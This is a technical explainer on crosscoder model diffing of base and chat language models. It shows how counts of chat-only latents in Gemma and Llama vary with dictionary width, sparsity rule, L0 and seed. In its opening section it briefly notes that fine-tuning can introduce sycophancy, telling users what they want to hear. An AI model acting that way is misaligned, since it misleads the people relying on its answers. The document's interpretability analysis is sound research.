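# Counting new features in chat models: how dictionary size, sparsity, random seed and layer change the answer

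## What is counted when a base model is compared with its chat version

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a neural network. Researchers often compare a base language model with its chat version. The base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The chat model starts from the base model's weights and is trained further, mostly on conversations, to follow instructions and answer questions. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model with downloadable weights, and Meta's Llama 3 models come in both forms.

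This second round of training takes far less computing than the first, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and therefore easier to study than a whole model. They also point out that fine-tuning often introduces problem behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare studying only the changes between models to code review, where an engineer reads what changed since the last version rather than the whole program.

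Researchers can measure how much a chat model differs from its base model by breaking the internal states of both into a shared list of parts and counting the parts that only the chat model seems to use. For the same pair of Gemma models, this count has been 265, 3,176 and 134, depending on how researchers trained the list.

### From activations to latents

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. It holds a vector for each token of the text, and each layer in turn adds something to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Minder and colleagues take their activations from the middle of the stack, where they expect the richest representations.

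The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary, and an algorithm might recover the dictionary from enough examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this decomposition has the same mathematical form as classical sparse coding, which engineers have long applied to images and audio.

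The standard tool for learning such a dictionary from one model is the sparse autoencoder. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ whose entries are mostly zero, and a decoder turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

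Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Training adjusts all the weights so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ comes close to $\mathbf{x}$ while few entries of $\mathbf{f}$ are above zero. This requires no labels, so a person or another language model works out afterwards what an entry stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. It consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", but the two terms are worth distinguishing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as part of the autoencoder, not the data. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "latent" because it has not yet been established whether these entries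 match the model's own features.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, learns one dictionary for both models at once. Training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two lists of features with no shared numbering, which would then have to be matched.

Training begins by running the same text $x$ through the base model and the chat model and recording the activations of each at the same layer, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$. A joint encoder then takes both vectors and computes one activation for each latent $j$:

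$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the latent's encoder weights, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because $f_j(x)$ is a single number for both models, a latent cannot be active for one and inactive for the other.

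What differs is the decoder. Each latent has two directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the crosscoder builds a separate reconstruction for each model $m$, starting from a constant vector $\mathbf{b}^{m}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 3 on some token, a chat direction of length 2.0 and a base direction of length 0.1. It then adds a vector of length 6.0 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 0.3 to the base reconstruction, so for practical purposes it describes something in the chat model only. Kissane and colleagues (2024) released the first open crosscoder for Gemma with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. In a reply under that post, a commenter describes a crosscoder as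 a sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activation vectors, with some small changes.

### Two training rules

Unless training encourages sparsity, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents on every token, and the dictionary would explain nothing. Two sparsity rules matter here, and both use a latent's activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths (norms). Below, $B_j$ is the length of latent $j$'s base direction and $C_j$ is the length of its chat direction.

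The L1 crosscoder charges for that quantity. In the form that Lindsey and colleagues give, with a weight $\mu$ on the penalty, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}}(x) = \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\,(B_j + C_j)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors and the third is the penalty. The latent in the example above adds $3 \times (2.0 + 0.1) = 6.3$, times $\mu$, to the penalty on that token. The norms have to be in the formula because training could otherwise halve every activation, double the length of every decoder direction, and so halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often prevent this by fixing all decoder directions at length one, but a crosscoder can't, because the lengths are used to compare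 the models.

The BatchTopK crosscoder has no such charge. Following a method that Bussmann and colleagues developed for single models, it ranks latents and discards all but the strongest. For a batch of $n$ tokens and a chosen number $k$,

$$f_j^{\text{train}}(x_i) = \begin{cases} f_j(x_i) & \text{if } f_j(x_i)\,(B_j + C_j) \text{ is among the } n k \text{ largest in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

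and training then minimizes the reconstruction errors, plus a small extra term that concerns unused latents. So the 6.3 that was a cost under the L1 rule is now a score, and the latent stays active on that token if 6.3 is high enough. The budget applies to the whole batch, so one token can take more than $k$ latents and another fewer. In the single-model tests of Bussmann and colleagues some tokens used only one latent and others more than 80. After training there is no batch to rank against. A fixed threshold takes over, which researchers estimate by averaging the smallest surviving score over many batches.

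### Width, L0 and the other terms

A handful of terms describe any crosscoder, and a count means little without them.

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. The researcher picks it before training, often as a multiple of the length of the activation vector. For Gemma 2 2B, where that length is 2,304, a multiple of 32 gives a width of 73,728. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that this choice is separate from the number of features the model has, which nobody knows.

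L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Under BatchTopK, the researcher sets L0 directly through $k$, and the later threshold keeps it close to that value. Under the L1 rule, a larger penalty $\mu$ gives a lower L0, but reaching a particular value takes some trial and error. At a width of 73,728 and an L0 of 100, fewer than one latent in 700 is active on a typical token.

A dead latent is one that never or almost never activates. It counts toward the dictionary's width but describes nothing, and it tends to stay dead because an inactive latent gets almost no training signal. The extra term in the BatchTopK loss counters this by training a group of dead latents (usually 512) to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Minder and colleagues drop dead latents from their analyses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different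 developers, uses the percentage of dead latents as one of its standard checks on a crosscoder.

The fraction of variance explained measures how good the reconstruction is, relative to a crude guess that always answers with the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{h}(x_i) - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{h}(x_i) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

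A value of 0.8 means that the squared error is a fifth of the crude guess's. Allowing more active latents generally improves this value, so two crosscoders can be compared on it only if their L0 is similar.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, especially the initial weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different dictionaries.

### The relative norm difference

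Once training ends, each latent has two decoder norms, and comparing them is what produces the count. Minder and colleagues turn the comparison into a score between 0 and 1, the relative norm difference. With $B_j$ and $C_j$ again for the base and chat norms, it is

$$\Delta_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C_j - B_j}{\max(B_j, C_j)}\right)$$

A latent with a base norm of zero scores 1, one with a chat norm of zero scores 0, and equal norms give 0.5. For a latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1, the difference is 1.9. Dividing by the larger norm gives 0.95, and adding 1 and then halving gives a score of 0.975. If the base norm were 1.7 instead, the difference would be 0.3, the ratio 0.15 and the score 0.575.

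Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it scores 0.1 or below. Latents with other scores have no label. The latent that scores 0.975 is therefore chat-only, and the one at 0.575 is shared. A chat-only latent can have a nonzero base norm, because the 0.9 cutoff only requires the base direction to be at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. In a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

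The published counts use this definition of chat-only latents. The label is based on the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors in a trained dictionary, one for each model. It does not establish that the concept is missing from the base model, so Minder and colleagues check that with a separate test, Latent Scaling.

### What the count is meant to show

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain the reasoning behind the score in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the crosscoder never needs that concept's latent to reconstruct the base model, so the latent's base norm should be zero. The number of such latents would then indicate how much chat tuning adds rather than reuses. Earlier studies mostly suggested that fine-tuning shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already had, but Minder and colleagues consider the evidence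 inconclusive. A reliable count would help settle the question, and the counted latents would give safety researchers a short list of things to inspect.

The first result, from Lindsey and colleagues, looked promising. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, less than half a percent of the dictionary, and the two shared nearly all the rest. The team acknowledged that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable. Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B.

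Even a perfect count of this kind would miss some of what chat tuning does, because the score compares only the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. A latent whose vectors are equally long but point in different directions still counts as shared. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions had little or even negative correlation, and suspected that the chat model was using old concepts in new ways.

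The count also leaves out anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which seems to be a lot. Dumas and colleagues fed modified base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how close the output came to the real chat model's predictions. Adding their crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models closed about 60% of the gap, and so did adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had missed.

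The word "adds" is also a problem. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from one that already existed in the base model but is now active in other contexts. Either could appear as a chat-only latent.

### Why the number depends on the training settings

Activations can be measured, but the latents used to describe them come from solving an optimization problem, and the researcher chooses most of that problem's terms. The number of chat-only latents therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the researcher's choices, as does the number of clusters that a clustering program returns.

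Leask and colleagues give a toy example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would use only one. Training for sparsity favors the second description, even though the network's own features are the six simple ones. Both dictionaries reconstruct their input without error, but counting latents would give six for one and nine for the other.

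The number of chat-only latents found in Gemma can also depend on how finely the dictionary divides features. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found three latents connected with the chat model's refusals: one responds to requests for harmful instructions, one to stereotypes about groups of people, and one to sensitive content in general. A coarser dictionary might have merged them into a single refusal latent, and a finer one might have split them further. Either would change the count without any change in the two models.

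The data are not always enough to choose between such descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Training may also miss the best solution, because the loss has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give this as the reason that autoencoders differing only in their seed learn different sets of latents. They conclude that a dictionary is best treated as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

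The form of the penalty can matter more than any of this. The L1 penalty adds the two decoder norms separately, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that this encourages latents to belong to one model. When the penalty uses a single norm over both decoders, exclusive latents do not emerge.

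## The counts published for Gemma and Llama, and the settings behind them

The counts in the table below come from nine trained crosscoders. Four are for Gemma 2 2B, four for two Llama models, and one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues trained six of them, Lindsey and colleagues trained one, and Kissane and colleagues trained another. The ninth comes from *Cross-Model Crosscoder*, a Hugging Face page describing a near-repeat of Minder's Gemma run. One Gemma dictionary appears in two rows because two teams counted its latents.

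| Model pair and source | Width | Layer | Sparsity rule | L0 | Training text | Runs | Chat-only | Base-only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1 million | middle | L1 | not stated | not stated | 1 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 | no count |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 13 | L1 | 81 | Pile and LMSYS chats, 400M tokens | 1 | about 225 | about 60 | no count |
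| The same dictionary, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 13 | L1 | 81 | as above | 1 | 265 | 98 | 14,652 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 13 | L1 | 101 | FineWeb and LMSYS chats, 100M tokens each, two passes | 1 | 3,176 | 1,437 | 53,569 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 13 | BatchTopK | 100 | as above | 1 | 134 | 5 | 62,373 |
| Gemma 2 2B, *Cross-Model Crosscoder* | 73,728 | 13 | BatchTopK | 100.5 | FineWeb-Edu and LMSYS chats, 100M tokens in all | 1 | 3 | 4 | 39,711 |
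| Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues | not stated | middle | L1 | 201 | not stated | 1 | 2,442 | no count | no count |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues | not stated | middle | BatchTopK | 200 | not stated | 1 | 97 | no count | no count |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Minder and colleagues | not stated | middle | L1 | 110 | as for Gemma | 1 | 1,844 | no count | no count |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Minder and colleagues | not stated | middle | BatchTopK | 100 | as for Gemma | 1 | 17 | no count | no count |

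The LMSYS chats are real conversations between people and chatbots. The Pile, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are large text collections, and the last two come from the web. Nobody reports repeating a run with a second seed, so none of these counts has an error bar.

### The range for Claude

The Claude row is useful for little beyond its order of magnitude, because Lindsey and colleagues give only a range and don't say how far apart two decoder norms had to be for a latent to qualify. They also leave out L0 and the training text, and they ask readers to treat the note like results from a lab meeting.

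The follow-up by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, on smaller Claude-like models, states a cutoff (relative norms above 0.95 or below 0.05) but gives no totals. It also reports that the two models in a pair consistently had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. In Gemma, however, chat-only latents outnumber base-only ones by 2.7 to 1 in the recount of the Kissane dictionary, 2.2 to 1 in Minder's L1 crosscoder and 27 to 1 in the BatchTopK one.

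Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce their symmetry in synthetic data with a known number of exclusive features. The learned proportions followed the true ones. This and the lopsided Gemma result led them to suspect that the symmetry came from their own models or training setup. So the ratio of chat-only to base-only latents, like the counts themselves, varies from one setup to another.

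### The Kissane replication

Kissane and colleagues wanted to know whether the three groups in the Claude result would appear in an open model. They took most of their settings from experience with single-model autoencoders and did no systematic tuning. Their crosscoder had a width of 16,384, about seven times the length of Gemma's activation vector, and explained about 78% of the variance in each model. They considered this good enough for interpretability research but saw substantial room for improvement.

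The code in *crosscoder model diff replication* has a default seed of 49 and reads activations at the input to block 14. Minder and colleagues read them at the output of layer 13. Both number the layers from zero, so these are the same point in the network, and the Gemma rows describe the same activations.

Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. They didn't know whether the imbalance was a fact about Gemma or an artifact of training. Minder and colleagues applied their own cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same dictionary and counted 265 and 98, with 14,652 shared latents and 1,369 that fit none of these categories. Their chat count was about 18% higher and their base count about 63% higher.

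The most likely reason is that the two teams used different cutoffs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* points out that a standard crosscoder practically never learns a base direction of exactly zero length, so a cutoff is needed. The scores also differ between papers. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, divides the length of the base direction by the sum of the base and chat lengths. A latent at Minder's cutoff, with a base direction one fifth as long as the chat direction, scores about 0.17 on that scale. Requiring the chat direction to make up 0.9 of the summed length would mean a ratio of nine to one, whereas Minder's 0.9 requires only five to one.

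### Minder's two Gemma crosscoders

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same activations, with settings chosen to give them about the same L0. They set $k$ to 100 for BatchTopK. For L1, a penalty weight of 0.04 left L0 at about 112 after the first pass through the data, and raising the weight to 0.041 for the second pass brought it down to 101.

With width, text and L0 held fixed, switching from L1 to BatchTopK cut the chat-only count from 3,176 to 134 and the base-only count from 1,437 to 5. Most of the drop comes from removing the L1 penalty, which can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model has the concept.

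This is the best-controlled comparison in the table, though one other setting also changed. The decoder directions started at a length of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one, because Minder and colleagues found the starting length crucial for getting either to converge. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed the activations somewhat better, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text, against 84.4% for the L1 crosscoder. Either difference seems unlikely to account for much of the factor of 24, but no run rules it out.

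The two Llama pairs support the same reading. BatchTopK cut the chat-only count by a factor of 25 in Llama 3.1 8B and by a factor of 108 in Llama 3.2 1B. The crosscoders were matched a little less closely here. For the 1B model, the L1 crosscoder ended at an L0 of 110 and the BatchTopK crosscoder at 100, and Minder and colleagues accepted the difference because retraining would have been expensive. For the 8B model, they started the BatchTopK crosscoder with shorter vectors (0.3) and lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to prevent dead latents. The effect clearly varies in size, but its direction is the same in all three pairs, and small mismatches like these seem unlikely to have produced it.

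### Counts as shares of the dictionary

A dictionary with more latents has more chances to contain chat-only ones, so it's natural to divide by the width. For the three Gemma dictionaries behind the best-known counts, this gives:

- 265 of 16,384, or 1.6% (Kissane's dictionary)
- 3,176 of 73,728, or 4.3% (Minder's L1 crosscoder)
- 134 of 73,728, or 0.18% (Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder)

Minder's L1 dictionary has a larger share of chat-only latents than Kissane's. It is 4.5 times as wide, so an equal share would have produced about 1,190 chat-only latents, but it has 2.7 times that many.

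The denominator also includes dead latents, which could never have been chat-only. In Minder's L1 crosscoder they make up 8.1% of the dictionary, and removing them raises the chat-only share from 4.3% to 4.7%. The correction is small there, but 43% of the dictionary in *Cross-Model Crosscoder* is dead.

The shares for Llama are partly guesswork, because Minder and colleagues don't state the dictionary widths. They trained the 1B crosscoders with the same pipeline as for Gemma, which implies 32 latents per activation entry. Llama 3.2 1B has activation vectors of 2,048 entries, so the width would be 65,536 and the shares 2.8% for L1 and 0.03% for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues don't give this ratio for the 8B model. If it was also 32, the width would be 131,072 and the shares 1.9% for L1 and 0.07% for BatchTopK. That is a reasonable guess, since width isn't among the changes they list for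 the 8B BatchTopK crosscoder, but it's worth checking the released dictionaries before citing a share for either Llama model.

### What else changed between the rows

It is tempting to read the move from 265 to 3,176 as the effect of a wider dictionary. The models, the layer, the type of penalty and the cutoff are all the same in those two rows. But a good deal else changed along with the width:

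- L0 went from 81 to 101.
- The general text went from the Pile to FineWeb.
- The conversations went from plain "User" and "Assistant" labels to Gemma's own chat format.
- The learning rate doubled, and the starting length of the decoder directions went from 0.08 to 0.05.
- Kissane's code rescales the activations of each model separately, and Minder and colleagues describe no such step.

Minder and colleagues suggest two causes for Kissane's lower count, the chat format and the smaller width. There is only one run on each side, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

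The rescaling gets less attention, but it directly affects the score. Minder and colleagues observe that Gemma's chat activations are larger than its base activations, which lengthens the chat directions and raises all the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the chat activations were 20% larger. A latent whose chat direction is 4.2 times as long as its base direction after rescaling would score 0.88 and not count as chat-only. Without rescaling, the ratio would be about 5.0 and the latent would count. It is unknown how many latents are close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

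*Cross-Model Crosscoder* uses the same width, layer, sparsity rule and $k$ as Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder, so the two match on the settings people usually report. Its crosscoder also explains almost the same share of the variance (87.7% for the base model and 86.7% for the chat model, against 88.1% and 87.0% for Minder's). Yet it has 3 chat-only latents, while Minder's has 134.

Dead latents alone don't seem to explain the gap. If the 31,625 dead latents had been active, and chat-only at the same rate as the others, the count would have been about 5. Other possible causes are the smaller amount of training text, the switch to FineWeb-Edu, the separate rescaling, the gradual lowering of $k$ from 1,000, and chance.

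The count of 3 comes from one developer's model card, which is weak evidence, and a dictionary with 43% dead latents may have trained badly. So 3 shouldn't replace 134 as the best BatchTopK count for Gemma, but it is a reason to doubt that another team repeating the work would get close to 134. A count as small as 134 can change by a large factor if a hundred or so latents fall slightly on the other side of the cutoff.

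Comparisons between Gemma and Llama have the same weakness, so the counts can't be used to rank the models by how much chat tuning changed them. The BatchTopK counts are 134 for Gemma 2 2B, 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. But the models differ in size and developer, and the crosscoder widths probably differ too. The 8B crosscoders also use twice as many latents per token, and Minder and colleagues swapped some of Llama's chat-format tokens for other strings.

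### The missing sweep

Researchers could settle most of this by training many crosscoders on one base and chat pair, varying width, L0 and seed one at a time, and counting the chat-only latents in each. Nobody appears to have published such a sweep. Minder and colleagues list the gap among their limitations, writing that they cannot say "what the impact of hyperparameters like width and sparsity will be."

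The closest early work is a sweep by Lindsey and colleagues over the number of latents and training steps. They wanted to find the best dictionary for a given amount of compute. Their crosscoders covered the layers of a single model, so the sweep gives no count of chat-only latents.

More recent work has mostly changed the method instead of measuring how the old one's results vary with its settings. *Delta-Crosscoder* adopts BatchTopK because of Minder's results. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary before training into shared latents and latents exclusive to each model, and fixes each exclusive latent's decoder weights for the other model at zero. This makes exclusivity exact, but the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, so their count couldn't go in the table above as a finding.

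Computing time is a poor excuse for the gap, at least for Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues estimate 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each crosscoder, plus 8 hours on a faster H100 to collect each model's activations, which many runs can share. Three widths, three L0 values and three seeds make 27 crosscoders, or about 270 A100 hours if the average width is close to theirs. Running Latent Scaling would add 6 H100 hours per crosscoder, or 162 in total.

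## Setting the sparsity penalty

Anyone training a crosscoder has to choose a sparsity rule, L1 or BatchTopK, and decide how strict to make it. The penalty weight sets the strictness for L1, and $k$ sets it for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues held L0 at about 100 when they switched rules, so the Gemma counts are good evidence about the effect of the rule but almost no evidence about the effect of its strictness.

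At that L0, the L1 crosscoder had 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK one. Minder and colleagues trace the excess to two faults in the L1 loss, called Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. Either can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also has.

### Complete Shrinkage

Complete Shrinkage affects concepts that both models have but that are weaker in the base model. A milder form, called shrinkage or feature suppression, occurs in ordinary sparse autoencoders, where an L1 penalty makes each latent's contribution smaller than it should be. In a crosscoder, the penalty reduces both models' contributions by the same amount, so the smaller one can reach zero while the larger one is still substantial.

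A constructed case shows the effect. Suppose that whenever some concept occurs, it adds a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. One latent describes the concept, and its reconstructed contributions have lengths $c$ and $b$. With squared error and a penalty weight $\lambda$ (Minder and colleagues call theirs $\mu$), training minimizes

$$(1.0 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda\,(c + b)$$

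The last term is the sum of the two lengths because the L1 rule charges for activation times $B_j + C_j$. No term contains both $c$ and $b$, so each has its own solution:

$$c = 1.0 - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad b = \max\left(0,\ 0.3 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Each contribution shrinks by $\lambda/2$ until it reaches zero. The relative norm difference then depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Chat contribution | Base contribution | Relative norm difference |
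|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The two models are the same in every row. The latent crosses the 0.9 cutoff at $\lambda = 0.25$ and is counted as chat-only from there on. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it looks exactly like a concept that chat tuning created, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

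Concepts that are nearly as strong in the base model are less likely to be miscounted as chat-only. If the true base contribution were 0.6, $\lambda$ would have to reach 1.0 before the latent counted as chat-only. Large contributions also reduce the risk. With true lengths of 10 and 3 and $\lambda$ at 0.6, the score would be only 0.86. The latents at risk are therefore those with small, already unequal contributions. Gemma's base activations are generally smaller than its chat activations, which may partly explain why the L1 crosscoder has more chat-only latents than base-only ones.

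The values of $\lambda$ in the table aren't comparable with the weights in real training runs, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the activations and the form of the loss. Minder and colleagues, for example, write the two error terms as lengths rather than squared lengths. This changes the formula for the shrinkage but not its direction.

Adding the two norms separately causes the distortion. If the penalty were instead $\lambda\sqrt{c^2 + b^2}$, a single norm over both contributions, the best solution would shorten $c$ and $b$ in the same proportion, and the score would stay at 0.85 for every $\lambda$ until the latent vanished. Minder and colleagues make the same comparison by plotting the gradients of the two penalties. Under the summed norms, the gradient pushes the smaller direction toward zero much faster. This fits the earlier finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues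 that exclusive latents don't emerge under a single norm, which makes a single norm an unattractive fix for anyone who wants to find such latents.

Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of this shrinkage in Gemma. If training cuts a base direction to zero while the base model still has the concept, the missing part has to end up in the base model's reconstruction error. They therefore compared how strongly each chat-only latent's direction appears in the base error and in the chat error. In the L1 crosscoder, some latents appeared in the base error at about half their strength in the chat error. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, this ratio was close to zero. The older L1 dictionary that Kissane and colleagues trained had even higher ratios than Minder's L1 crosscoder, so the problem isn't limited to one training run.

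### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder represents the concept with a chat-only latent for the chat model and with other latents for the base model, so a shared concept looks new.

In the simplest version, a pair of one-model latents replaces a single shared latent. Take a latent with an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 1 and 1. Leaving out the weight $\lambda$, its L1 cost on a token is

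$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$$

Now split it into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 2, a norm of 1 for its own model and a norm of 0 for the other. The cost is

$$2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$$

The shared and split versions reconstruct the activations identically and have the same penalty, so the L1 loss does not favor either. But the split version has two active latents on the token instead of one, and only the split version adds a latent to the chat-only count.

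Minder and colleagues also describe a messier and probably more common situation, in which the two models use the same concept on overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose the concept occurs on 100 tokens, with 60 in both models, 30 in the chat model alone and 10 in the base model alone. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, one for each group of tokens. An L1 crosscoder can do equally well with two, a chat-only latent for the 90 tokens where the chat model uses the concept and a base-only latent for the 70 where the base model does. With the same activation and norms as before, both dictionaries have a total penalty of 320.

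The dictionary with two latents also leaves a slot free for another feature, so limited width pushes training toward it. Both dictionaries have one chat-only latent, so the error affects what that latent means more than it affects the count. Two thirds of the chat-only latent's activations are on tokens where the base model also uses the concept.

To look for such pairs in Gemma's L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues compared the chat direction of every chat-only latent with the base direction of every base-only latent. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the two directions in each pair are nearly identical. They then checked whether the latents in each pair tend to be strongly active on the same tokens. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some of these they were almost never active together. Other pairs overlapped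 substantially.

The pairs that overlap are examples of decoupling. Those that don't are harder to classify, since the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places. That is a real effect of chat tuning, but calling the chat half of such a pair a new concept would be misleading.

An experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggests how pairs like this arise. They generated artificial activations for two models that had exactly the same features, and varied how often each feature occurred in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that rarely occurred in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models.

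The 109 pairs account for at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so matched pairs are only a small part of the excess. But decoupling can also occur when the base side rebuilds the concept from several latents that each contribute a little, which a search for near-identical directions would miss. Minder and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how strongly the chat-only latents' directions appear in the base model's reconstruction. Many had values in the same range as shared latents.

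### How BatchTopK avoids both faults

Under BatchTopK, the decoder norms affect only how latents are ranked. Once a latent is selected, training sets its two decoder directions to whatever reconstructs the activations best. In the constructed case above, their lengths are 1.0 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.85, below the cutoff. Making $k$ smaller might keep the latent from being selected, but it wouldn't shrink the base direction to zero.

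Decoupling then uses more of the budget, because a pair of one-model latents takes up two places where a shared latent takes one. For the concept that occurs on 100 tokens, the accurate dictionary uses 100 places and the one with two latents uses 160. The 60 places saved can go to other latents and improve the reconstruction elsewhere. The accurate dictionary needs a third latent, though, so this advantage could disappear in a dictionary with very few latents to spare.

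The results for Gemma fit this account. Minder and colleagues repeated their search for matching directions in the BatchTopK crosscoder, this time comparing the chat-only latents with every latent that scores below 0.6, and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Their later tests flag about two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents as false, but only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134.

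The L1 crosscoder's reconstruction still closed the same share of the gap to the chat model's predictions as the BatchTopK crosscoder's did, roughly 60% over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. So the two dictionaries capture about the same amount of chat behavior, and the sparsity rule mostly changes how they divide it among latents and which of those latents look exclusive.

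### BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues illustrate it with two latents competing for one place. A shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model, for a total of 1.2, while a chat latent reduces it by 1.0 on the chat model and not at all on the base model. The shared latent gets the place because its total is larger, even though the chat latent is more useful for the chat model. To match a shared latent, a latent that helps only one model has to reduce that model's loss by twice as much as the shared latent reduces the loss on each.

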